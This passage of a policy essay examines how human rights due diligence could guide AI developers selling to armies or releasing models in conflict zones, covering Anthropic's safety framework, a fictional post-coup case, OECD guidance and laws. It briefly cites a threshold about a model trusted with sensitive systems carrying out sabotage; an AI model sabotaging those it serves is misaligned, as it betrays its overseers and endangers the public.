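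Selling a general-purpose model before a war would rarely meet either test. The risk grows when a company adapts a system for a particular unit, receives specific and credible reports of crimes, and continues to help. AI suppliers may find it harder than arms makers to argue that their involvement ended with the sale. According to SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), many military AI products are likely to need constant monitoring, updates and refinement while armies use them. An engineer may therefore improve a targeting system after such a report, knowing more about the reported crimes than the person who first sold it.

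Before August 2025, Microsoft could say that it faced no specific allegation about Unit 8200's recordings. After its own review confirmed parts of the allegations that followed, continuing the same services would have looked much worse to a prosecutor. Microsoft may have acted on principle, but it also had a good legal reason to act.

The International Criminal Court's jurisdiction is also limited. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, so it would normally have no jurisdiction over an American strike in Iran. Palestine has joined, so the court has jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza. Elsewhere, national prosecutors are more likely to bring a case, and some apply a lower standard of intent, as in Sweden's Lundin case.

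### When staff and data centres become targets

A supplier's employees are normally civilians, and nobody may attack them. They lose that protection if they take a direct part in the fighting, and only for as long as they do so. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's interpretation, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people, would cause that harm fairly directly, and is designed to support one side against the other, whatever the person's private motives.

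An engineer who improves a general model in California does not meet this test, but a contractor who sits with a targeting team and adjusts the software for a planned strike probably does. Many jobs fall between the two, such as remotely repairing a targeting system during a battle, and whether they meet the test depends on how closely the work relates to a particular attack. The Global Network Initiative advises companies to look more carefully at contracts under which their staff provide specialist support. This is good advice for the staff too, many of whom probably do not know that the law could treat their work this way.

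Buildings can lose protection from attack even if the people inside do nothing wrong. According to SIPRI, in 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates that also served many civilian customers. American ownership would not have made the data centres lawful targets, because the usual test of military use and military advantage still applied. Iran would also have had to take precautions and call off any attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

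An attacker can seldom tell from outside which servers do military work, and may assume they all do. The developer might not know either, because its models often run in a cloud partner's data centers. Before selling to an army, a developer should therefore find out where the military version will run and which civilian services share the site. If it can't get the two separated, it should at least tell its civilian customers, who may otherwise learn only after a bombing that, for example, a hospital's records were stored in the same building as a targeting system.

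## Can it guide the release of a general-purpose model to the public?

Heightened due diligence assumes that a company has a specific place to study and a partner to influence. A developer often has neither when it releases a model to the public, because it may gain users in most of the world's countries on the first day and will know little about any of them. Under a contract with an army, it would at least know who the customer is.

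The process can still guide part of the decision. If the developer hosts the model itself, due diligence can help it decide whom to refuse in a dangerous country, what to hold back there and how to withdraw. Once the developer publishes the weights, most of the process stops working. Developers' own safety frameworks are better suited to dangers that have little to do with any one country, such as help with building a biological weapon.

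### How developers decide now

Developers rely on lists of supported countries, usage policies and frontier safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. For its riskiest models, a developer may also vet each customer.

Country lists are the least precise of these tools. Anthropic's rules depend on where a user is and who owns the user's company, so a dissident and an intelligence officer in the same city get the same access. A country can also stay on the supported list after war breaks out there, until someone at the company decides to remove it.

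Safety frameworks are newer. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute on AI governance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds that call for stronger safeguards:

- The model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
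- It could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access to sensitive systems, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

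None of the four mentions a war, a coup or human rights. The third depends partly on how people use the model, and Anthropic expects it may one day apply to systems inside governments, but it concerns sabotage by the AI, not abuse by the government. Anthropic acknowledges that risks other than catastrophic ones matter too, and leaves them to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Its framework is one of twelve, so it cannot represent the whole industry.

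In October 2024, Anthropic outlined an "enhanced due diligence" process for customers who need looser safeguards, for example to test a model's safety (Anthropic, 2026). It would judge these customers by their trustworthiness and by how beneficial their intended use was. Those criteria are sensible, but a company could apply both without studying a conflict. A respected contractor with a useful product might still sell it to one side in a civil war.

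### Staged access to Mythos

Anthropic showed that a developer can release a model in stages. In April 2026 it announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix such flaws before attackers found them.

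Access then changed several times within a few months:

| 2026 | Who could use models of this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, in a restricted version called Claude Fable 5; vetted partners, in a less restricted one called Mythos 5 |
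| 12 June | No customers, after an order from the US government |
| October | Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access |
| November | The public, through Fable 5.2; vetted security teams and life scientists, through Mythos 5.2 |

A week before the June release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the robust safeguards that a general release would need. It said that making safeguards both strong and precise was difficult because defenders and attackers ask similar questions. Nolan then reported the launch of Fable 5 in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Its safeguards were strong but not very precise. The chatbot passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic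 Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Diverting questions on a whole subject is easier than telling a defender from an attacker, which may explain why the launch followed so soon.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the later public and restricted versions are the same underlying model, with different safeguards and customers. This is encouraging for due diligence because a developer doesn't have to choose between releasing a model to everyone and releasing it to no one.

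Anthropic chose its June partners partly by how many people an attack on their software could hurt. For most partners, it estimated that number at more than 100 million. This criterion measures what the UN calls scope, and it favours large suppliers. The only power company in a small country at war would score badly, even if its customers had no other source of electricity and the country's enemies were already attacking it. The choice is still defensible, because a repair to widely used software also protects people in war zones if somebody there installs it.

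The shutdown on 12 June had nothing to do with human rights, but it revealed a practical problem with excluding particular users. The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using the two models, including the company's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that wanted to refuse one country's secret police would face a harder version of the same problem, because secret police don't usually identify themselves when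 they register.

### Safety frameworks and due diligence compared

| | Anthropic's safety framework | Heightened due diligence |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A model's abilities and, for one threshold, how far people rely on it | Signs of conflict in a country, or a new product that a party to a conflict may misuse |
| Whose harm counts | Society as a whole, when it faces catastrophe | Anyone whose rights the product may affect, including people who never use it |
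| Whom the company consults | Its own experts, usually some trusted outsiders, and sometimes an external reviewer | The people at risk, local groups and independent specialists |
| What it publishes | A risk report every three to six months, with some parts removed | Enough for outsiders to judge its response, unless that would endanger someone |
| Whether benefits can justify harm | Yes, and the company has to explain how | No |
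| What stops a release | A decision by the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | A decision by the company, which should stay out if the risk is too high |

The difference in triggers matters most, because a developer that uses only one process will miss dangers that the other would reveal. Testing a model's capabilities won't alert the developer to a coup, and analysing conflict in one country won't show that the model can help a stranger elsewhere make a virus.

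Anthropic's framework is clearly better on disclosure than heightened due diligence, which lets a company keep nearly all its reasoning private. Anthropic has to publish reports on a schedule, mark each passage it removes, and show the full report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures. But Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a report's substance only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information.

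Due diligence handles consultation better than Anthropic's procedure for writing a risk report, which includes no step for hearing from people who might be harmed. That omission makes some sense for a pandemic, where everyone is at risk, but much less for surveillance, since the people under surveillance often know best how the police would use a new tool.

Neither process contains an automatic stop. The closest is Anthropic's promise about its most capable models. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise no longer applies if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead. In other cases, Anthropic may pause but does not have to.

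Capability tests and human rights assessments both combine evidence with judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

### An invented example: a model after a coup

Velmara is an imaginary country of 20 million people. Its army has just overthrown the elected government. Strikes continue in the cities, and a militia in the north has ended its ceasefire. A foreign developer with no staff in Velmara is about to release a model that can read huge collections of documents, write software and converse in the main local language. The developer plans to offer the model as a hosted service now and publish the weights in six months.

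The trigger step is easy. The UN Working Group lists an irregular change of government as one sign that a company should do more, and Easterday lists the release of a product that a party to a conflict may misuse as another. A framework based only on capability would produce the same result after the coup as it did the day before.

For the conflict analysis, the developer has to find out who is fighting whom, whom the new government is arresting, and how it finds them. Without local staff, the developer depends on exiles, journalists, aid workers and hired specialists. Their accounts will give a less complete picture than a visit would, but analysing one country is manageable.

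The worst likely use of the model is for police to load the messages from thousands of seized phones into it and ask who organised a strike. This is ordinary document analysis, which a model could do well without coming near any of Anthropic's four thresholds. The army could also use the model to write propaganda in minority languages. Lawyers and clinics would use the same abilities to draft petitions and translate medical advice.

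The developer's own records are a less obvious danger. The developer needs to keep some of what users type to detect misuse. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days' retention by default for its Mythos models. In Velmara, a month of conversations could include those of strike organisers who had asked the model for help.

The seized phones rank first because torture and death are grave and irreversible, even if the victims number only a few hundred. To judge likelihood, Easterday suggests looking at users' motives, their technical skill and practical barriers such as access to computing power. The police have the motive, and a hosted model requires little skill and no special equipment. Propaganda would reach more people but do most of them less harm, so it ranks lower unless the analysis shows that it could set off ethnic killings.

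The developer decides to refuse accounts to the security services and their known contractors, and to block bulk analysis of private messages for everyone in Velmara, while allowing ordinary use to continue. It then consults people from the country about the plan. Journalists point out that they analyse leaked documents in much the same way, so the developer vets a few newsrooms and exempts them from the block. Anthropic uses a similar method for security teams, but here a conflict analysis determines who needs vetting.

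The developer can close an account within minutes and, unlike Telenor, has no local staff for the army to threaten. But it has hardly any other leverage over the government. Officers can sign up through a front company or hide their location, so the developer has to look for suspicious behaviour, such as one account uploading private chats from hundreds of different phones.

Usage records and a complaints channel help with tracking. Easterday recommends opening such channels to people who don't use the product. This is essential in Velmara, because the person whose messages the police are reading is not the customer.

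If the blocks fail, the developer can move toward exit by closing more of the service. The developer should give clinics and other ordinary users time to save their work, and should delete the records it no longer needs.

A hosted service therefore passes the test fairly well. Its weak points are that customers can disguise themselves and that monitoring users conflicts with protecting them. Both problems are serious, but a developer can reduce them.

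### The same model as open weights

Six months later the developer considers publishing the weights, and most of this falls apart.

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Trigger | It applies to every conflict in the world at once, because people anywhere can get a copy |
| Conflict analysis and consultation | Possible before release, but only for a sample of countries |
| Ranking | Possible, though the developer has to assume that some users will remove the safeguards |
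| Action | Training and testing before release; advice and newer versions afterwards |
| Leverage | Licence terms that a military government can ignore |
| Tracking | Press reports, outside researchers and complaints, with no usage records |
| Exit | None |

The police in Velmara can now run the model on their own computers. The developer cannot see the seized messages, close an account or restore the block on bulk analysis. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and Easterday warns that updates may not reach parties to a conflict who are using older versions. Stopping work on the model would not affect anyone who already has a copy.

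Publishing the weights does remove two dangers. A clinic with its own copy can keep using it if the developer leaves or a foreign government orders a shutdown, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. The developer also has no record of what the strike organisers asked, because their questions never leave their own machines. The open version would be safer for some people in Velmara, at least if they can afford a computer that runs it.

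Because the later steps are no longer possible once the weights are published, the developer should treat the hosted period as a trial. Before it begins, the developer could write down which findings would stop or delay publication. Suppose it closes 30 accounts in four months because police were using them to analyse seized phones. It would then know that police want this ability, and that publishing the weights would give them access nobody could cut off. If it published anyway, it could hardly argue that it was merely linked to the arrests that followed. Easterday observes that in a conflict, a company's link to a harm can quickly become a contribution if it fails to act.

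A developer can still learn little about other countries from a trial in one. Before an open release, it could study a few very different conflicts and look for misuses that recur, such as sorting seized messages. It could then try to reduce the model's ability to help with them during training. This is about as much as the developer can do, though it is cruder than the process the UN guidance describes, and the training might also make the model less useful to journalists.

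### Measuring the risk to rights

A developer can test a model's output to help rank the risks, in addition to using interviews and forecasts. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) turns parts of the UN's approach into such a test. The evaluator picks a task through which a model could affect people's rights, designs measures of how bad, how widespread and how likely the harm is, and interprets the results for each right.

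The researchers tested the method on political news. During a presidential debate in September 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected 14 news articles about the claim and asked five models to write headlines for them, using 12 versions of the instruction. They chose headlines because newsrooms already use AI to write them and many readers read only the headline.

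For the right of access to information, the researchers sorted headlines by whether they said the claim was false, implied it was false, or left it uncorrected. Across all five models, 53.3% of headlines corrected the claim explicitly, 28.2% implied it was false, and 18.5% left it uncorrected. Claude Sonnet 3.7 left the fewest uncorrected (13.8%) and Llama 4 Maverick the most (24.8%).

To measure scope, the researchers counted how often the uncorrected headlines named the group that the claim targeted. Claude's mentioned ethnicity 72.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 51.9%, which they took as a sign that Claude's rarer failures could do more harm to Haitians. These percentages are shares of each model's failures only. Claude produced uncorrected headlines that mentioned ethnicity in about 10% of all cases (13.8% × 72.8%). GPT-4o's failure rate lay between Claude's and Llama's, so its figure would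 be between about 7% and 13%, and either model could be the safer one on this measure.

To assess the effect on freedom of thought, the researchers placed each model's headline on a left–right scale and compared it with the one the newspaper printed. The models significantly exaggerated the original slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did.

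Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high and to access to information as medium. The high rating is hard to reconcile with a 3% rate of exaggerated slant. It seems to depend on counting extra mentions of ethnicity as a harm, but a headline may name Haitians because the story is about them. The automatic labels also matched human labels only about 79% of the time, so small differences between models may be due to labelling errors.

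The method is valuable mainly because others can repeat the test and dispute the ratings, which they cannot do with most of the judgements in a conflict analysis. The researchers concede that their measures fit one American story in English and would need substantial changes for medicine or law. They left out whether victims could recover from the harm because that depends on what people do with the output. They also warn that companies could use such scores for publicity without changing anything.

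The developer in the Velmara example could adapt the method by writing a set of fictional seized messages and measuring how often the model names the organiser in each local language, first with its safeguards on and then with them removed. The difference between the two rates would show how much protection disappears when the weights become public. The test could not show whether the police would use the model this way, so the developer would still need to talk to people from Velmara.

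### Harm that crosses borders

One objection to using heightened due diligence here is that its geographic triggers can miss many of a model's harms. Someone in a peaceful country can use a model to attack a hospital in another peaceful country, and no list of conflict zones would have prompted extra checks.

The UN Guiding Principles provide a partial answer, since they tie a company's effort to the risk of severe harm, whatever its source. Easterday likewise warns companies not to equate conflict with risk, because a technology company may have little effect on some wars and do serious damage in fairly peaceful countries.

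This supports the general principle but not the conflict-zone method. Mapping the grievances of two communities won't help against a cyberattack that could start anywhere. The developer needs to know what the model can do and whether its safeguards work, which a safety framework covers. The developer should therefore base the strength of its safeguards everywhere on the model's capabilities, and use conflict analysis to decide where to add restrictions or protections of its own.

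### Ranking rare catastrophes

Severity is also a poor guide when one of the possible harms is enormous. A model might add a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people, and a one-in-ten chance that police use it to jail 500 dissidents. If only severity counts, the disaster comes first, however remote it is. Multiplying each harm by its probability gives an average of 100 deaths against 50 prisoners. But if the true chance of disaster is one in ten million, the average falls to 10 deaths. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so these averages are less exact than they look.

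One response is to cover both kinds of harm in a single process. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for the voluntary guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It adapted one of the institute's scales for rating the size of an impact, adding factors that could make an impact catastrophic for society. It also argues that the two kinds of harm overlap, since many small harms can add up to a large one and catastrophes tend to hit disadvantaged people hardest.

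That is a good reason for the two groups of specialists to talk to each other, but a shared scale of impact doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate. A large developer can mostly avoid the problem by giving each subject its own staff and budget, since a company that trains frontier models can afford to study both bioweapons and Velmara's police. It has to rank the two only when a single decision affects both, such as whether to keep users' conversations for monitoring.

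### People who lose access

Withholding a model can hurt the people due diligence is supposed to protect. In a war zone, a doctor with no specialist to call or a refugee with no interpreter may need the model's help. Developers who use country lists can easily overlook this harm, because removing a country costs a global developer little revenue and spares it a difficult investigation. The buyers who stopped buying Congo's minerals made a similar calculation, and it hurt miners who had no connection to any armed group.

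Supplying the clinics doesn't excuse selling to the police, but the developer has to consider how its withdrawal would affect the clinics. Easterday suggests asking whether vulnerable users have a critical need for the product, and whether the company could reduce the risk by limiting the service or who can buy it instead of withdrawing. The developer of a hosted model will usually be able to reduce the risk this way.

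The guidance is less helpful about countries that a developer has never served. There is no exit to assess because nobody there loses a service, but a doctor there is no better off than one whose access the company cut. A developer could reasonably ask the same questions about never entering a country as about leaving one. For each country it doesn't serve, it should at least be able to give a better reason than not having looked into it.

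### When a rival will release it anyway

The last objection is that one company's refusal to release a model achieves little if people can get a similar one elsewhere. Easterday concedes that restricting a product may send abusive users to less scrupulous suppliers. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

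How much it helps to delay access depends on the task. Velmara's police could probably sort seized messages with an older open model, so refusing them the newest one might protect few people. Delay helps more when few other models have the ability. In the first two months of restricted access, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. The benefit was smaller than that number suggests, because finding flaws had become faster than checking and repairing them.

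Competition has already weakened a safety framework. Anthropic used to promise to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In February 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and stopped promising to follow those recommendations if other developers did not. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about the constraints than to retain commitments the company would not follow.

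Both are right, because the new policy is more candid but also confirms that a voluntary promise may last only as long as keeping it doesn't hurt the company too much. Anthropic did add a check that requires the board and the trust to also approve the risk report if an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The UN standards give such arguments less weight. A rival's conduct can affect whether leaving would help anyone, but it doesn't excuse a company from addressing its own part in a harm.

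Developers could make refusals more effective by acting together. The companies that host the strongest models could agree to refuse Velmara's security services and share signs that help identify disguised accounts. Because anyone can download open models, the agreement would work only for abilities those models don't yet have.

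## What would make it binding on AI developers?

No major AI law yet requires a developer to study a conflict before it releases a model or sells one to a government. Governments have agreed on voluntary guidance that applies ordinary due diligence to AI, but it mentions conflict zones only in passing. Laws in Europe and the United States deal with the release of powerful models, but they concentrate on catastrophes and largely leave out military customers.

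A binding duty needs an authority that can ask for the conflict analysis, check that the developer finished it before deciding, and penalise a developer that did not. California can already fine large developers that break their own published safety rules, and lawmakers could extend that approach to conflict. It would be hardest to apply when a developer sells to its own government, where the danger may be greatest.

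### What the OECD asks of developers

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which National Contact Points apply, ask companies to carry out due diligence. In February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how to do this for AI. All OECD members, 17 other governments and the European Union back the guidance, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026). Both the Guidelines and the guidance are voluntary.

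It covers companies that do any of the following:

- supply what AI development needs, such as data, money, chips and cloud computing
- design, build, release or run AI systems, including by distributing open-source software
- use AI in their own business, as banks and manufacturers do.

A frontier AI developer does the second of these, and a developer with its own cloud business also does the first. The guidance still applies to a company that publishes its model's weights.

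The process has six steps:

1. Put responsible conduct into company policy, make senior managers responsible for it, and set risk thresholds that trigger a closer look.
2. Identify and assess the harm the company's AI might do, including through foreseeable misuse.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Tell the public what the company found and did, with allowance for commercial confidentiality.
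6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

On the last step, the law firm Freshfields lists five possible remedies, among them compensation and guarantees that the harm will not happen again.

The OECD's second step lists conflict zones, along with areas with high levels of corruption or abuse, as examples of settings that can make an AI system riskier. The OECD wants companies to look harder at their most significant risks, but its assessment step includes no separate study of a conflict, so a developer could follow it without identifying the parties to the conflict.

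The advice on sales is more useful to a developer with government customers. The OECD suggests setting criteria for flagging high-risk sales and investigating flagged sales before approving them. It also suggests training staff to consider how customers will use the product, and making responsible conduct part of the sales team's incentives. A developer could add these checks to the ones it already runs for sanctions and export controls. After a sale, it can pressure the customer by withholding updates, support or server capacity. That works only if the customer depends on them, and an army running a model on its own computers may not need them for months.

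The OECD's examples of high-risk uses include policing, border control and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but not military targeting. It drew the examples from the EU's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct. The AI Act exempts military systems, which may explain the omission.

The OECD advises developers to consider deploying a system gradually as evidence about its risks emerges. It acknowledges that licence terms are harder to enforce once anyone can download the model. If severe harm is happening or significant harm is imminent, the OECD considers it important to stop development and deployment until the company can manage the risk. This is the closest its deployment advice comes to a rule on when to hold a model back.

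The OECD is more lenient than the UN in one respect. It lets a company consider an AI system's benefits when choosing how to reduce a harm, whereas the UN's 2012 guide never allows a benefit in one place to offset a harm in another. A developer that wanted to keep serving an abusive ministry would find that easier to justify under the OECD's version.

### When a developer contributes to a customer's abuse

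The OECD also gives an example that helps clarify the UN Guiding Principles' unclear distinction between contributing to an abuse and being directly linked to it. In the example, a company sells a system that monitors workers' emails and behaviour, with too few safeguards, to an employer known for illegal union-busting. The employer uses it to find and dismiss workers organising a union. The OECD concludes that the seller contributed to the abuse, because the system's intended use was likely to cause harm and the customer's record made harm more likely.

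In a second version, a university buys the same system for a productivity study and then uses it to secretly monitor its staff. The seller did not contribute to the abuse, because neither the customer nor the stated use gave reason to expect it.

A general-purpose model sold to a ministry with a record of torture falls between the two. The customer is an obvious risk, but nobody designed the model for repression. The OECD requires a contribution to be "substantial", so a developer could argue that it supplied an ordinary tool. That argument would be weak if the developer had adapted the model for the ministry's intelligence service, and weaker still if it had ignored a warning. The OECD adds that a link can become a contribution if a company keeps doing business with a partner without addressing the harm.

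### Using the guidance in a complaint

The OECD describes the guidance as a resource for National Contact Points deciding complaints. A complainant can now ask specific questions, such as whether the developer had criteria for flagging risky sales and whether the disputed sale met them. The outcome would only be a recommendation. If a case took as long as Telenor's, the developer would have replaced the model several times before it ended.

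OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, recommends using the guidance in complaints. But it is disappointed that the text does not list the many harms AI can do or address governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI in repressive states. In TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, trade unions also objected to the missing risks.

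The OECD left out specific risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. That is reasonable for technical risks, which change quickly, but governments have long misused surveillance and will not stop soon. OECD Watch's second criticism is slightly too strong, because the guidance does warn against helping to repress peaceful protest. It also tells companies to "consider not entering or withdrawing from" places where they cannot respect human rights.

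In *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Linis-Dinco criticizes the wording of that passage because the OECD asks companies only to "consider" such decisions. She wants binding laws instead, and warns that due diligence may become a public relations tool. Her criticism of the wording is fair, because a company that briefly considered leaving and then signed the contract would have complied with the passage.

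### The UN's work on AI and business

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which developed heightened due diligence, has written about AI but not about the companies that make it. The group's *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) covers governments and businesses that buy AI systems without developing them. It deals mainly with systems built for a single task, which excludes most of what frontier developers sell, but it notes that the duty to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life.

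For developers, the Working Group points to B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office that applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Its work includes an analysis of how companies have responded to generative AI, according to Sustainable Brands. B-Tech explains the existing standard but cannot enforce it.

Focusing on buyers is still useful because a large buyer can ask for things a developer would not offer. If a health ministry made a conflict analysis a condition of its contract, the developer would have a commercial reason to do one. The Pentagon used the same kind of buying power to opposite effect when it required suppliers to accept any lawful use.

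The Working Group also found gaps in the binding rules. The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems in Europe but lets companies export them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, exempts national security and defence, and mostly lets each state decide how far to apply it to private companies.

### Binding laws and the decision to release

| Rule | Does it reach the decision to release? | Military and national security |
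|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: rights assessment | No, it applies to organisations that use certain systems | Exempt |
| EU AI Act: duties on the most capable models | Yes, and the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Systems used only for these purposes are exempt |
| California's SB 53 | Through disclosure and the developer's own rules | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity |
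| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly through disclosure | Sets no conditions on sales to armed forces |
| Export controls | Yes, for controlled products sent abroad | A licence can allow sales to foreign armies; domestic sales are not exports |

The AI Act's rights assessment sounds closest to human rights due diligence, but the developer does not have to carry it out. An organisation must describe how it will use a high-risk AI system, which groups of people the system could harm, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and all users of certain kinds of system. The Act calls these organisations "deployers", although in ordinary speech the developer is the one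 that deploys a model.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet bind anyone. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must test it, assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The Act counts serious effects on fundamental rights as systemic risks, so a regulator could ask a developer about surveillance as well as bioweapons. However, the Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market, so a developer could assess that risk thoroughly without considering the model's effects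 in a civil war in Africa.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on a new model's catastrophic risks when they release it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A police force that used a model to find and torture dissidents one at a time would probably never reach that threshold. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

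SB 53 lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, though it does not forbid a risky release. The fine is small for a large company, but the law makes a voluntary promise enforceable without the state having to write the promise. The weakness is that a company can promise less, or rewrite the framework before a difficult decision.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The final Act does not include the ban and takes effect in January 2027. A rule that can stop a release is apparently much harder to pass than a reporting requirement.

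Export controls can stop a sale, so they are stronger than any disclosure law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. The rule would have exempted open weights, and American export rules generally do not cover software published for anyone to download. A developer can therefore escape most of these controls by publishing its model's weights, but it then loses nearly all its leverage over the people who use the model.

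The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation comes closest to linking export control with human rights due diligence. If an exporter's own due diligence shows that a customer intends to use surveillance technology for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of war, the exporter must notify its government, which can then require a licence. The rule covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance, so a general-purpose model would normally fall outside it. It also favours careless exporters, since a company that never investigates its customers has nothing to report.

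### Proposals for a heightened duty

Several groups have proposed stronger duties for technology companies in conflicts. The most detailed proposal, which concerns Myanmar, would require all states to make heightened human rights due diligence compulsory for technology companies in conflict zones, and to mandate annual published assessments of how their algorithms affect minorities and political dissent. A UN-backed body would audit major social media platforms and could demand internal data on which posts they promote or hide. The proposal also calls for a fund for victims of abuses caused by AI, and for sanctions on supplying Myanmar's military with facial recognition and predictive policing software.

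Assessors in the existing schemes mostly see what the company chooses to show them. This is one of the schemes' worst weaknesses, and access to data would fix it. But the UN cannot order a private company to open its records, so governments would have to give the auditors that power in national law.

The audit would also need to change for a model developer, which has no feed of ranked posts. Auditors would instead examine the accounts it closed in each country, the requests its model refused and the warnings its staff received. They could do much of this work with totals and samples, without reading every user's conversations, which would matter in a country where a leaked conversation could get someone arrested.

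Most of the other proposals concern military AI:

| Who | What they want |
|---|---|
| Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* | A shared framework for responsible behaviour by industry |
| Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI in the military domain* (2026) | Companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until there are international rules and effective safeguards |
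| Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) | Companies and states to stop providing AI for military targeting |
| PAX's *When algorithms go to war* (2026) | Companies to carry out human rights due diligence so that their products do not contribute to violations |

In an article from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Khotcholava argues that states need such a framework because companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before an army uses it. This is a good reason to start due diligence during development. By the time a military customer signs a contract, the developer has already decided how the model handles uncertain information and may have little time to change it.

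The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain has written guidance for industry as well as for states and armed forces, according to *Responsible by Design*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

Privacy International's proposal to halt supplies is much stronger than a due diligence duty. In a statement to UN talks in June 2026, it also asked companies to carry out human rights due diligence on their military business. The two demands are compatible if the halt covers targeting and due diligence covers everything else, such as translation and logistics. But a government that has just used AI to choose a thousand targets is unlikely to agree to a halt, so the due diligence demand has a better chance of being adopted.

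On 13 November 2026 the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, published *AI in conflict: the time to disarm AI is now*. According to Ancsy (2026) in *Európa Tanács*, he called for rules on military AI that keep life-and-death decisions under human judgement and responsibility. He was addressing governments, which were about to meet in Geneva to discuss a treaty on autonomous weapons. Ancsy mentions no duty for companies to carry out due diligence.

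Governments have so far given little attention to companies' role. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that private companies featured only marginally in the June talks, even though they develop, supply and maintain much of the technology. Delegates focused on the law of armed conflict and said comparatively little about human rights law.

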